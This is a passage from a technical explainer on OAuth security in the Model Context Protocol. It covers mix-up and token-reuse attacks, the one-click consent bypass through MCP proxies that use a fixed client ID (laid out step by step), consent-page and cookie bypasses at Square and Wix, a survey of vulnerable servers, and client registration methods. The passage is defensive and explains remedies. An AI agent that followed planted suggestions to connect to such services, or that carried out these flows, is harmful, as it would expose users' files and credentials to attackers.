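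The response doesn't identify the server that sent the code. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett's standard adds an `iss` parameter containing the authorization server's issuer identifier, so the response in step 4 would include `iss=https://login.storage.example`. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires the client to record the expected issuer before it opens the browser, and to compare it with `iss` before sending the code anywhere. The two values must match exactly, including any trailing slash. The assistant recorded `https://login.leases.example`, which doesn't match, so it discards the response and the attacker never receives the code.

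Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett argue that the `iss` value doesn't need a signature, because the response comes from the honest server and anyone able to alter it on the way to the client could read the code in it without a mix-up attack. The attacker could instead claim the storage company's issuer in his own metadata, so that the client records the wrong value. The `issuer` comparison during discovery prevents this, so a client that skips it can't rely on the `iss` check.

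The defence fails if the honest server leaves out `iss`, which MCP only recommends that authorization servers send. When a response arrives without it, the client checks the metadata of the server with which it began the flow. If that server advertises support for `iss`, the client must reject the response. Otherwise it proceeds. In a mix-up attack, that server belongs to the attacker, who doesn't advertise support, so the assistant goes on to step 5 and sends him the code. The storage company can protect its users only by sending `iss`, because the client doesn't check the company's metadata during this flow.

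The standard allows a client to refuse to work with any authorization server that does not send `iss`, but the client would then lose access to honest services that have not adopted the parameter. *SEP-2468* (Lauber, 2026), the proposal that added the check to MCP, cites this uneven support as the reason for recommending that servers send `iss` while requiring clients to validate it. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to require servers to send it.

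Lauber also considered giving the client a different redirect URI for each authorization server. That doesn't work well with client ID metadata documents, because a fixed file cannot list a redirect URI for every server the client might connect to.

Separate redirect URIs are also not enough. Würtele and colleagues describe agent platforms that connect to many services for their users and accept connectors, or "toolkits", from the public. In their example, the user's session records that she started with the attacker's toolkit, but the authorization code arrives at the honest toolkit's redirect URI. A platform that doesn't compare the two still sends the code to the attacker. He can then inject it into a connection of his own, which gives his account on the platform control of the victim's storage.

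Würtele and colleagues accept the issuer check as a substitute for that comparison only if, among other conditions, the platform identifies each authorization server by its issuer rather than by endpoints entered individually. Otherwise a contributor could pair the storage company's real authorization endpoint with his own token endpoint, and the platform would have no validated issuer to compare with `iss`.

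### A token at the wrong service

A malicious MCP server can try the tokens it receives at other services. A token's audience prevents this only if the client sends `resource`, the authorization server records its value in the token, and each resource server checks it. If the authorization server ignores `resource`, the client and the resource servers can't compensate.

The attacker can use the storage company's authorization server instead of running his own. His MCP server lists `https://login.storage.example` as its authorization server, and its 401 response specifies the scope `files:read`. The assistant's checks during discovery succeed because the attacker gives his own server's address correctly and the storage company's metadata is genuine. The user sees a genuine consent page for letting the assistant read her files. The authorization code comes from `login.storage.example` and the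 assistant redeems it there, so the PKCE and `iss` checks both pass. The assistant then sends the token to the MCP server it is connecting to, `mcp.leases.example`, and the attacker tries to use the token at the storage company.

The `resource` parameter should stop this attack, because the assistant used it to request a token for `mcp.leases.example`. An authorization server that supports the parameter can refuse to issue a token for a service it doesn't know, or issue one that the storage company's server will reject. A server that ignores the parameter may issue an ordinary token for the user's storage account. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that resource indicators bind tokens to the intended service only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". The protocol requires clients to send the parameter regardless.

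MCP also forbids clients from sending a server any token that wasn't issued by that server's authorization server. This rule doesn't help here, because the attacker's server chose which authorization server to name. The storage company's MCP server must verify that each token was issued for it, so it should reject a token with no audience if it follows the specification. But the token might still work at the company's ordinary API, which MCP does not govern.

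RFC 9728 provides another check. An authorization server can publish a list, `protected_resources`, of the services that may use it. If the storage company published a complete list, the assistant could see that `mcp.leases.example` was not on it and stop before opening the browser. The list is optional, partly because some authorization servers work with an open-ended set of services.

Honest MCP servers can also undermine the audience check. Suppose an outside company runs an MCP server in front of the storage company's API. The easiest design is *token passthrough*, in which the MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server and forwards it to the API. Anyone with a stolen token for the API could then use the MCP server as a proxy to extract data. The MCP server might be unable to read its clients' tokens and therefore unable to tell the clients apart. The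 API's logs might also show the requests as coming from the wrong program, which would make a later investigation harder.

The Model Context Protocol therefore prohibits MCP servers from accepting or forwarding tokens meant for other services. The outside company needs two tokens for each user. The assistant obtains one for the MCP server, and the MCP server acts as an OAuth client to obtain the other from the storage company's authorization server. If both services check token audiences properly, each rejects tokens meant for the other.

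Under this design, the outside company holds credentials for many people's storage accounts. If it uses a single client ID, the storage company can't tell which of the outside company's clients started a request. The assistant also can't confirm that the outside company obeys the ban, because it can't see what that company's server sends to the API.

An attacker can capture a client's own credential in much the same way. Some clients authenticate by signing a short statement that names its intended audience, often by the address of the authorization server's token endpoint. In the *audience injection attack* that Würtele and colleagues describe, the attacker's authorization server publishes an honest server's token endpoint as its own and gives the client the same client ID that the honest server issued. The client names that endpoint in its signed statement but sends the statement to another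 endpoint, which the attacker controls. If the client uses the same key with both servers, the attacker can present the statement to the honest server and impersonate the client. The preferred remedy is to name the authorization server's validated issuer identifier as the only audience. The attack does not affect an assistant that is a public client and has no signing key.

### What to ask before the first connection

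A server can pass all these checks and still be malicious. The attacker can get a valid HTTPS certificate for `leases.example`, publish accurate metadata, send the correct `iss` value and accept only tokens meant for his server. The checks confirm that the assistant is connected to `mcp.leases.example`, but not what the operator will do with the rent clause. The display name in the metadata is unreliable because the operator writes it and could enter the storage company's name. RFC 9728 lets a third party sign the metadata to vouch for its accuracy, but signatures are optional and clients may ignore them.

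The user or her employer therefore has to decide whether to trust the service. The host should ask before it sends the first request, since an unsafe client can be compromised during discovery, before any consent screen appears. At that point the host knows the server's address, where it got the address and what the assistant wants to send. A prompt could look like this:

```
Connect to a new service?

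Address:       mcp.leases.example
Suggested by:  a web page the assistant read (rent-tips.example)
Will receive:  the rent clause from lease.pdf

You have not connected to this service before.

[Don't connect]   [Connect]
```

The host's own code should fill in these lines, because if the language model wrote them, text planted on the web page could influence the description. The user learns from the second line that she didn't choose this service herself, and from the third what she would be giving away. If the host does not yet know what the assistant will send, it can list the data the assistant can access.

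If the service requires sign-in, the host should also show the authorization server's address before it opens the browser. In the token reuse attack, the user would see that an unfamiliar lease-comparison service is sending her to sign in at `login.storage.example`, where she already has an account. The host could refuse to continue unless the storage company lists the new service as one of its own. The host should ask the user again if the service later names a different authorization server.

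The user can judge whether she wants to compare leases and whether the clause may leave her computer. But she can learn little about the operator's honesty from a hostname, so a company with sensitive documents has good reason to allow only services it has vetted.

Installing a local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server calls for a stricter prompt, because the server is a program that runs on the user's machine with the same privileges as the client. MCP requires clients that offer one-click installation to show a dialog with the exact command in full, including its arguments. The dialog must warn that the command runs code and may be dangerous. The client must wait for explicit approval and let the user cancel.

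Truncating a command can hide a harmful part that follows a harmless beginning. One example in the guidance starts a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. A dialog that cut the command off after the package name would hide the upload. The guidance also recommends that clients highlight dangerous patterns and run local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network.

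Even the full command shows only which program will start, and that program may be malicious, or legitimate but flawed. In JFrog's sample configuration for mcp-remote, the command contains the standard program for running JavaScript packages, the name mcp-remote and a server's web address. A user who read all of it would have found nothing suspicious, because the malicious part arrived later, in the server's metadata. A sandbox could have limited the damage even after the user approved the command.

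## Why consent must be recorded for each client

If an outside company's MCP server sits in front of the storage service and holds its own storage token for each user, it is an MCP proxy server. Even if both companies are honest, an attacker can use the proxy to read the files of a user who approved it weeks earlier, and the user may only have to click a link for this to happen.

### One client ID for every agent

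Suppose the outside company is called Bridge and runs its proxy at `https://mcp.bridge.example`. A developer registered Bridge by hand at the storage company and received the client ID `bridge-mcp`. Bridge sends that ID to `login.storage.example` no matter which agent is calling, so the storage company sees only one client, even though thousands may be connecting through Bridge.

Bridge would have to register new agents automatically at the storage company to give each one its own ID, and few companies allow that. *When MCP Meets OAuth*, by the security company Obsidian Security, reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization servers tested (4%) supported dynamic client registration. Obsidian attributes this to the spam, phishing and denial-of-service attacks that open registration makes possible. Bridge also can't forward the assistant's own token, because MCP forbids token passthrough.

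The proxy therefore registers agents itself. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes this in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, does not support dynamic client registration, so a FastMCP server that relies on it names itself as the authorization server in its metadata, registers MCP clients itself, and connects to Entra ID as a single client. Companies also build such proxies in front of their own products. Obsidian Security found that software providers usually do this, since it lets them keep their existing sign-in systems.

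The result is one OAuth flow inside another. The assistant registers with Bridge and sends the user to Bridge's authorization page. Bridge then sends her to the storage company, identifying itself as `bridge-mcp` and including its own `state` value to match the response to the assistant's request. The storage company returns a code to Bridge, which redeems it for a storage token, which it keeps. Bridge then issues a second code to the assistant, which redeems it for a token that works at Bridge.

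### An attack that needs one click

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists four conditions that together make the attack possible:

- The proxy uses a fixed client ID at the third-party service.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves.
- The third-party authorization server sets a consent cookie after the user's first approval.
- The proxy does not obtain consent for each client before it forwards the user.

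Suppose all four hold for Bridge. The attacker who ran the lease-comparison service now writes a client instead.

1. The user connects her assistant through Bridge. The storage company asks whether Bridge may read her files. She approves, and the company sets a cookie in her browser that records her approval of `bridge-mcp`.
2. Weeks later, the attacker registers a client with Bridge. He gives `https://leases.example/callback` as its redirect URI and receives the client ID `c9d2`.
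3. He sends the user a link to Bridge's authorization page. The link contains `c9d2`, his redirect URI and a PKCE challenge for which he holds the verifier.
4. She clicks the link, and Bridge forwards her browser to the storage company as `bridge-mcp`.
5. The storage company finds its cookie, skips the consent screen and returns a code to Bridge.
6. Bridge redeems that code for a storage token, generates a code of its own, and sends her browser to `leases.example/callback` with it.
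7. The attacker redeems Bridge's code with his verifier and receives an access token for Bridge.
8. He calls Bridge's tools as the user and reads her contracts.

The attacker started this flow himself, so the PKCE, redirect and audience checks all pass. The storage token never leaves Bridge, and the storage company's log shows Bridge reading files for a user who did approve Bridge. Bridge's standing approval works like the home files license of Hardy's compiler, and Bridge uses it for any client that requests access.

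FastMCP versions before 2.13.0 had this flaw. According to *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx*, Miggo's copy of the same advisory, a victim who clicked the link went through the whole flow without a prompt because they already had an Entra ID cookie.

### Removing one condition at a time

If Bridge had a separate ID at the storage company for each of its clients, the cookie from step 1 would cover only the assistant. The attacker's client would have an ID the user had never approved, so she would see a consent screen at step 5. Bridge can't arrange this alone, because it depends on the kind of registration that 96% of the servers in Obsidian's test did not offer.

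If Bridge accepted only clients that its own staff had registered, the attacker could not get a client ID tied to his redirect URI. He could use the assistant's ID, but Bridge would reject his redirect URI at step 4. However, Bridge would also reject every legitimate agent that its staff had not registered. The restriction also fails if an attacker can supply the redirect URI some other way. Obsidian Security found one server, which it does not name, that wrote the MCP client's redirect URI into the `state` value it sent to the third party. An attacker could put his own redirect URI there without registering a client.

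According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, the attack still applies to proxies that support dynamic registration, even though that registration method is deprecated. The preferred replacement, the client ID metadata document, does not obviously remove the danger, because an attacker can publish one on his own domain with his own redirect URI. A proxy that accepted any such document and forwarded users without asking for their consent would be as exposed as before.

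If the storage company asked for consent every time, the user would see a page at step 5, but it would name Bridge, the only client the storage company knows. She has used Bridge for weeks and might well approve. *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), a vulnerability record at the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL), notes that many providers legitimately skip consent for clients the user has already authorized. Consent can also be skipped without a cookie. The company that ran Obsidian's unnamed server had marked its proxy as a trusted client and switched consent off, so the attack didn't depend on any earlier approval.

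Bridge can remove the remaining condition on its own by asking the user at step 4 whether to approve the attacker's client. The Model Context Protocol requires proxies with fixed client IDs to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client, even if the third party also asks for consent.

### What counts as per-client consent

Per-client consent is one user's decision about one client. The proxy asks for it, records it under both the user and the client, and looks it up before forwarding that user for that client. Let *A* be the set of (user, client) pairs with a recorded approval at Bridge. Bridge may forward user *u* for client *k* only if

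(*u*, *k*) ∈ *A*.

Signing in establishes who the user *u* is, but not whether she consents to the client *k*. If she has to type her password after clicking an attacker's link, she proves her identity without approving or rejecting the attacker's client.

Consent at the storage company covers the pair (*u*, `bridge-mcp`). That pair is the same whether the assistant or the attacker's client started the request, so the storage company can't use it to tell the two clients apart.

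A general record at Bridge, such as a cookie containing `consented=true`, shows only that *u* has approved at least one client. Bridge would then apply the approval she gave her assistant to the attacker's client too. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires any consent cookie to be bound to a specific client ID.

### The order of the repair

With per-client consent in place, Bridge handles an authorization request as follows.

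1. It looks up the user and the client together. If it finds an approval that covers the request, it goes to step 4.
2. Otherwise it shows a consent page of its own. The page names the MCP client, lists the permissions requested at the storage company, and shows the redirect URI.
3. If the user approves, it stores her decision for that client ID. If she refuses, it stops.
4. Only then does it forward her browser to the storage company as `bridge-mcp`.

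The attacker's link now opens a consent page that names a client the user doesn't recognize and shows `https://leases.example/callback` as the destination. She may not notice that something is wrong, but the attack fails unless she approves.

Bridge has to do the lookup before the redirect because the storage company might not stop her to ask for consent. If Bridge waited until her browser came back, it could already have obtained a token for her storage account at the request of a client she had never approved.

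Step 1 is hard for a proxy without user accounts because, until the storage company has signed the user in, the proxy may have no way to identify her except by her browser. The guidance therefore lets a proxy store consent decisions in a database or in its own cookies. With cookies, each decision applies only to the browser where she made it, so she has to approve the assistant again if she switches to another one.

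### When the attacker approves his own client

A consent page alone does not stop the attack, because the attacker can fill it in himself. He opens Bridge's authorization page in his own browser and approves his client. Bridge replies with a redirect to the storage company. He stops his browser from following it, copies the address and sends it to the user. When she opens it, her browser goes straight to the storage company, which recognizes `bridge-mcp` and skips its consent screen. Bridge receives a code with a `state` value that belongs to an approved client, and sends its own code to the attacker.

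Obsidian Security demonstrated this against the MCP server of Square, a payments company. Square's server showed a consent page, but an attacker could bypass it with a captured link. The resulting token gave access to merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details. Square had responded to an earlier report by restricting the redirect URIs that new clients could register. Clients registered before the fix kept their old redirect URIs, and the attack still worked through them. Obsidian reported its findings in July and August 2025 to the affected companies, which fixed the flaws in late September.

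FastMCP's proxy repeated the mistake. It asked for consent but did not check that the browser returning from GitHub was the one in which someone had given it, according to a March 2026 advisory reproduced in NCSC-NL's record. The tester confirmed the attack only with GitHub. The advisory's conclusion that the flaw affected every sign-in provider that can skip its consent page is based on the source code. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw.

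Bridge must therefore tie each approval to the browser where it happened, which it can do with `state`. The Model Context Protocol requires a proxy to generate a random `state` value for each request and store it in a server-side session or an encrypted cookie. When the browser returns from the third party, the proxy must reject the response unless it carries the value stored for that browser. Each value works once and expires soon, for example after ten minutes. In the captured-link attack, the matching value is stored for the attacker's browser, so Bridge rejects the response from the user's browser.

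Bridge must also set the cookie or session that holds `state` only after the user has approved, immediately before the redirect. If it did so when the consent page loaded, the cookie would show only that the browser had opened the page. An attacker could then get a browser to carry the cookie without the user's approval, and according to the guidance, a crafted authorization request could bypass the consent screen.

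### Requirements on cookies, frames and redirects

Obsidian also got past the browser check on the MCP server of Wix, a website builder. The attacker again starts a flow in his own browser, but now he copies both the redirect address and the cookie. If he controls any subdomain of the same site, he can use it to plant his cookie in the victim's browser before sending her to the copied address. The `state` value and the cookie then match because both came from his flow. Obsidian had no compromised subdomain, so it simulated one by pointing a Wix subdomain at its own machine. The test therefore doesn't show that Wix had a compromised subdomain.

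Wix's cookie had three of the attributes that MCP requires. `Secure` restricts a cookie to encrypted connections, `HttpOnly` keeps scripts from reading it, and `SameSite=Lax` keeps the browser from sending it with most requests that other sites trigger. None of these prevents a subdomain from setting a cookie for the whole site. The `__Host-` name prefix prevents this, because browsers accept a cookie with that prefix only from the exact host that will receive it. MCP requires the prefix for consent cookies. It also requires a proxy to sign them or use server-side sessions, since otherwise anyone could write an approval into a cookie.

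The attacker may also try to make the user approve without knowing it. In *clickjacking*, he loads Bridge's consent page in an invisible frame on his own site and lines up the "Allow" button with something she wants to click. To prevent this, Bridge has to send a header that forbids other sites from framing the page. In *cross-site request forgery*, he makes her browser submit the approval form directly, without showing her the page. Bridge can prevent this by putting an unpredictable value in the form and rejecting any submission without it.

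Exact redirect matching also prevents misuse of the consent a proxy has recorded. If Bridge accepted the assistant's client ID with a different redirect URI, the attacker could use the user's existing approval to have an authorization code sent to himself, and she would see no consent page. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids wildcards in redirect URIs and requires the client to register again if its redirect URI changes.

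A redirect address can exactly match the one a client registered and still be harmful. In IETF's *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a discussion among the people who maintain OAuth, Parecki quotes a warning from OAuth's security standard that an attacker can correctly register a phishing site, then send a deliberately invalid request so that the server redirects the user there with an error. Refusing consent can also send the user to a phishing site. Corgea's *n8n has Open Redirect in MCP OAuth Consent Flow* describes a flaw in n8n, a task automation tool, in which clicking "Deny" sent the user to whatever address the client had registered. The Model Context Protocol recommends redirecting automatically only to addresses that the authorization server trusts. When a user refuses an unknown client, Bridge should keep the user on its own site and confirm the refusal there.

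### A sample grant record

The following invented records show what Bridge might hold after the user has approved her assistant and refused the attacker's client.

```
{
  "user":         "user@example.com",
  "client_id":    "a1f3",
  "client_name":  "Assistant",
  "redirect_uri": "http://127.0.0.1:8123/callback",
  "service":      "https://api.storage.example",
  "scopes":       ["files:read"],
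  "decision":     "approved",
  "decided_at":   "2026-09-01T09:12:00Z",
  "expires_at":   "2026-12-01T09:12:00Z"
}
{
  "user":         "user@example.com",
  "client_id":    "c9d2",
  "client_name":  "Lease Helper",
  "redirect_uri": "https://leases.example/callback",
  "service":      "https://api.storage.example",
  "scopes":       ["files:read"],
  "decision":     "refused",
  "decided_at":   "2026-09-22T18:40:00Z",
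  "expires_at":   null
}
```

Both records concern the same person, storage account and permission. A system that stored only "user@example.com has consented" would treat the two clients alike. With these records, Bridge forwards requests from `a1f3` and stops those from `c9d2`.

MCP only requires a proxy to keep a registry of approved client IDs for each user, but the remaining fields are a reasonable addition. Recording the redirect URI lets Bridge detect when a client has changed its address since the user approved it. Recording the scopes lets Bridge ask the user again when the assistant requests `files:write`. The client's name helps the user recognize the entry later, but it doesn't prove who wrote the program because the client supplied it.

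Recording the refusal mainly protects the user from repeated requests. Without that record, the attacker could send her the same link every day until she clicked the wrong button. He can get around it by registering again, since a new client ID has no record, but Bridge would then show her the consent page again rather than forward her.

### What a survey of live servers found

The largest study of how MCP servers implement these protections is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University and Central South University. The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for text and headers typical of MCP, and found 28,715 distinct combinations of IP address and port. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 gave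 a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that was not an MCP server.

| Authentication | Live servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row is probably less serious than it looks. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The paper doesn't give the size of the selection, so we can't estimate from it how many servers expose data like this.

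For the detailed tests, the researchers needed servers that let them register automatically. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. The researchers removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that required no authentication. They could not test another 573: 316 restricted access to a company's own users, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 did not offer the registration they advertised. They also excluded seven that returned a response without any action by the user, which left 119 servers.

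Zhou and colleagues connected to these servers with an ordinary MCP client, VS Code's Copilot, and recorded the traffic. Their software checked the recordings for some flaws and sent altered requests to test for others. A person checked the consent pages as the browser displayed them. The software raised 379 alerts. The researchers reviewed these by hand, confirming 325 and rejecting 54. They also found one flaw the software had missed.

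All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw. The researchers sorted the flaws into nine types in four categories. The last column of the table is an inference from how each flaw works, since the study did not test per-client consent as a remedy.

| Category (servers affected) | Flaw | Servers | Would per-client consent prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration (115, 96.6%) | Anonymous clients can register any redirect URI | 114 (95.8%) | It prevents silent theft, but the user can still approve by mistake |
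| | The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) | No, if the attacker uses the ID of an approved client |
| Delegated authorization (18, 15.1%) | The proxy requires PKCE from its clients but omits it upstream | 12 (10.1%) | No |
| | The proxy puts a redirect URI in `state` without protecting it | 7 (5.9%) | Only with the browser check on `state` |
| Open client environments (102, 85.7%) | The server accepts requests with no PKCE or with the "plain" method | 81 (68.1%) | No |
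| | The consent page does not show the redirect URI | 72 (60.5%) | Yes, if the page meets MCP's requirements |
| General OAuth errors (34, 28.6%) | The server accepts a redirect URI that differs from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) | No, and this flaw lets an attacker exploit an existing approval |
| | `state` is missing, fixed or predictable | 3 (2.5%) | No |
| | The server accepts the same code twice | 6 (5.0%) | No |

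Flaws in the "open client environments" category matter because MCP clients are typically public clients. Thirty-nine servers had flaws in three or more categories. The counts by type add up to 335, but the paper gives a total of 325. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion here.

Three case studies in the paper show that these flaws can lead to account takeover. On a server for monitoring application errors, an attacker could register his own redirect URI, send a victim an authorization link and receive her code. On a database management server, he could take a genuine request, replace the redirect URI inside its `state` value and have the victim complete it. On a server for shared documents, he could change the redirect URI and leave out PKCE, so that the stolen code was enough to get a token. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts and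 did not touch real users' data. Where a full attack would have required someone else's account, they confirmed the weakness on the live server and ran the rest in a controlled environment. The study is good evidence that these attacks were possible, but it does not report any against real users.

The researchers' reports led to nine CVE identifiers, the public catalog numbers for software vulnerabilities. Seven concern open registration, including the one for the error-monitoring server. The paper also names the identifiers for the document server and the exposed customer database.

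### How far the results reach

The most common flaw, registration with an arbitrary redirect URI, is partly a consequence of MCP's goals. A server meant to work with unknown web-hosted agents has to accept addresses it has never seen, and it can't distinguish a legitimate new agent's address from an attacker's. Zhou and colleagues recommend accepting only addresses that match an approved pattern. Obsidian Security saw some servers do this, allowing addresses on the user's own machine, address schemes belonging to known applications, and a list of approved domains. This is effective, but it excludes every web-based agent not on the list. A server that leaves registration open has to rely on the consent page to stop a malicious client.

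A consent page can fail even when everything else works. In the attack on the error-monitoring server, the attacker persuades the victim to click, and she then goes through the consent flow herself. OSV's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes open registration in Coroot, a monitoring tool, where an attacker could likewise send authorization links to signed-in users. Recording consent for each client limits a user's approval to one named program and one address, but it doesn't ensure that the program is trustworthy.

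The study's data also don't show how many servers were open to the one-click attack. All 119 servers allowed clients to register themselves, and 81 passed users on to another service, typically under a fixed client ID. Up to 81 servers may therefore have met the first two of MCP's four conditions. The paper does not report how many of those other services skipped their consent screen for returning users, or how many of the 81 servers forwarded users without asking them about each client.

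The 119 servers are 4.9% of the live servers that used OAuth, and they were far from a random sample. All of them offered dynamic registration, so the 96.6% rate for registration flaws applies only to such servers. The 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise it could not have had the most common flaw. The researchers could not test servers that only a company's own staff could access, and those may be better protected. FOFA and Shodan also miss many servers on private networks or behind firewalls.

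Duplicates affect the larger sample too. The researchers counted the 7,973 servers by internet address and port, so a service running on ten machines could count ten times. They examined the 1,118 servers that advertised registration more closely and found that about a third were redundant. The 40.55% without authentication is therefore a share of reachable addresses, which may differ considerably from the share of distinct services or of users at risk.

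## How a service knows which client is asking

Bridge's grant records distinguish the assistant from the attacker's client because each has its own client ID. That helps only if the program presenting an ID is the one the user meant to approve. Suppose the storage company's consent page reads "Assistant, from assistant.example, wants to read your files." The user will probably read this as one claim, but it can imply three, and the company has different evidence for each.

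| Claim | What can support it | Who can still make it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| The client is called "Assistant" | The client's own statement, or a review by the company's staff | Anyone, if nobody reviews names |
| The client belongs to `assistant.example` | A document on that domain, plus a redirect URI or signing key that ties the request to the domain | Someone who takes over the domain, or a program on the user's own machine |
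| The program now asking is the genuine assistant | Signed evidence from the operating system or the developer's server | Someone who gets the genuine signer to sign for him |

### An application that called itself Google Docs

In early May 2017, Gmail users received what looked like an invitation from one of their contacts to open a Google Doc. Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017) explains that the link led to the attacker's application, which asked for access to the user's account on the pretext of opening the document. If the user approved, the application sent the same message to the user's contacts. The attacker could do this without any passwords, as long as the request for access carried a believable name.

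Google ended the campaign within an hour of detecting it. In a statement reproduced by Fordham University (2017), Google said the campaign affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users and used contact information but exposed no other data. TechNewsWorld's *Google Neutralizes Docs Phishing Scam* says at least 1 million users were affected, citing Google's count of more than 1 billion monthly users. Google's figures don't support "at least", because 0.1% of 1 billion is 1 million and Google gave 0.1% as an upper limit.

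Google removed the fake pages and applications and sent updates through Gmail and Safe Browsing, its service that warns people about dangerous sites. The following week, Dark Reading's *Google Ratchets Up OAuth Policies in Wake of Phishing Attacks* reported that the company had also tightened its policies on third-party applications that use OAuth.

*Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) names Google as a company that can require developers to register before they use its services, so the malicious application presumably had a Google client ID. Registration did not stop the application from using a false name, but it gave Google a record to delete once the company knew about the attack.

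### Registration before the first connection

In *pre-registration*, a developer signs up with the service, enters the client's name, logo and redirect URIs, and builds the resulting client ID into the program. The service can require any proof, from a working email address to a signed contract. At a minimum, it has a record of who is responsible for the client.

An agent that connects to unfamiliar services can't rely on its developer having registered it with each one in advance. A server may not exist when a client ships, as Carleton and Parecki (2025) point out in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, the proposal that brought metadata documents into MCP. Unless the client has another way to identify itself, the user has to register it at each new service and paste the ID into the assistant.

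*Dynamic client registration* does the same job in one automatic request. The assistant finds the registration address in the authorization server's metadata and sends its name, logo and redirect URIs. The server replies with a client ID and sometimes a secret. Nobody has to sign in, so the server can check that the values are well formed but not that they are true. An attacker can register another "Assistant" with the same logo, and Parecki considers the redirect URI the only clue to which one is real. The URI is a weak clue if users never see it or if the server accepts any address, as most live MCP servers in the survey did.

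Open registration is also a burden to run. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, the same application registers separately on a Windows machine and a Mac, and an administrator may find hundreds of records for one program. The server can't easily tell which records are still in use. If it deletes one that is, the assistant sends the user to the sign-in page with an ID the server no longer recognizes. The server no longer has a trusted redirect URI, so it can't safely send her back. She sees an error, but the assistant receives no error message. Parecki notes that clients avoid this by registering again at every login, which creates more records.

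### A client ID that is a web address

A *client ID metadata document* removes the registration step. The assistant's developer publishes a small file on a domain they control, and the file's address is the client ID at every service. For the assistant it could look like this:

```
{
  "client_id":     "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name":   "Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:8123/callback"],
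  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["none"]
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* requires the first three fields. The last one identifies the assistant as a public client, meaning it has no key to prove its identity. The file is public, so it can't contain a secret.

When the assistant sends the user to `login.storage.example` with this client ID, the authorization server signs her in and then checks the client. The main checks are in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the working draft that defines the method.

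1. The address must use HTTPS and have a path after the domain. The server must not fetch it if it leads to a private or reserved network address.
2. The server fetches the file without following redirects. The draft recommends that it stop reading after 5 kilobytes.
3. The file must be valid JSON with the required fields, and its `client_id` must match the address character for character.
4. The redirect URI in the request must appear in the file.
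5. If the file names a signing method that the server supports, the server must require a signature when the client redeems its code. With `none`, it can't ask for one.
6. The server applies any policy it has for the domain, then shows the consent page.

The third check stops the attacker from copying the assistant's file to `leases.example`. If he leaves `client_id` unchanged, it doesn't match the new address, and if he edits it, the server treats him as `leases.example`. The fourth check stops him from using the assistant's real client ID with a redirect URI on his own website. He can still put the name "Assistant" in his own file.

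Parecki and Smith forbid developers to build the client's file from untrusted input. If `assistant.example` built the file from text in the web address, the attacker could craft an address on the genuine domain that produced a file containing his redirect URI, and the server would accept it.

If the developer lets `assistant.example` expire, whoever buys the domain can publish a new file at the old address and take over the assistant's identity at every service that accepts it. An honest owner can also change the file after users have consented, for example by adding a redirect URI. The draft lets each authorization server decide whether such a change requires fresh consent. However, the server must tie any remembered approval to both the client's address and the resource server, so approval for the user's files can't carry over to her calendar if the calendar is a separate resource.

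The three methods compare as follows.

| | Pre-registration | Dynamic registration | Metadata document |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service can verify | Whatever it asks the developer to prove | Only that the request is well formed | That the domain publishes the file and the file lists the redirect URI |
| What a remote attacker can forge | The name, if nobody reviews it | The name, the logo and all other descriptions | The name and logo, but only from a domain he controls |
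| What an unfamiliar service costs the agent | Someone has to register it by hand | One request, then an ID to store for that authorization server | Nothing more, once the file is online |

### Why MCP deprecated dynamic registration and why it persists

The Model Context Protocol made dynamic registration optional in November 2025 and deprecated it in July 2026, so new implementations should no longer adopt it. The maintainers had strong operational reasons. A service that reads metadata documents doesn't need a registration address that strangers can write to, and it handles one ID per application instead of one per installation.

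The security case is more mixed. Parecki argues that a service can investigate, remember or block a domain, whereas dynamic registration leaves it nothing to check a client's claims against. But he thinks a service that accepts every address without considering the domain is about as exposed to impersonation as it was with dynamic registration. The Model Context Protocol maintainers treat impersonation as a separate problem that exists with either method.

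Dynamic registration still works because many connections depend on it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) keeps it for authorization servers that can't read metadata documents. The protocol's policy guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so dynamic registration can't be removed before late July 2027. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* describes a company partway through the change, with an MCP server that still used dynamic registration and would accumulate many client records as a result.

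Clients also have a reason to keep dynamic registration, since dropping it would cut them off from every service that still relies on it. Under MCP, clients are supposed to use a pre-registered ID if they have one, then a metadata document if the server advertises support for it, then dynamic registration. They should ask the user for an ID only if all of these fail.

The new method is also unfinished. MCP's July text cites version 00 of the draft, but version 03, dated 2 November 2026, is stricter in places. For example, version 03 requires authorization servers to send the `iss` value that prevents mix-up attacks, while MCP only recommends sending it.

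During the transition, a service that supports both methods gets little protection from metadata documents if it treats all clients alike, because an attacker can still register under the name "Assistant" using the old method.

### A genuine document presented by the wrong program

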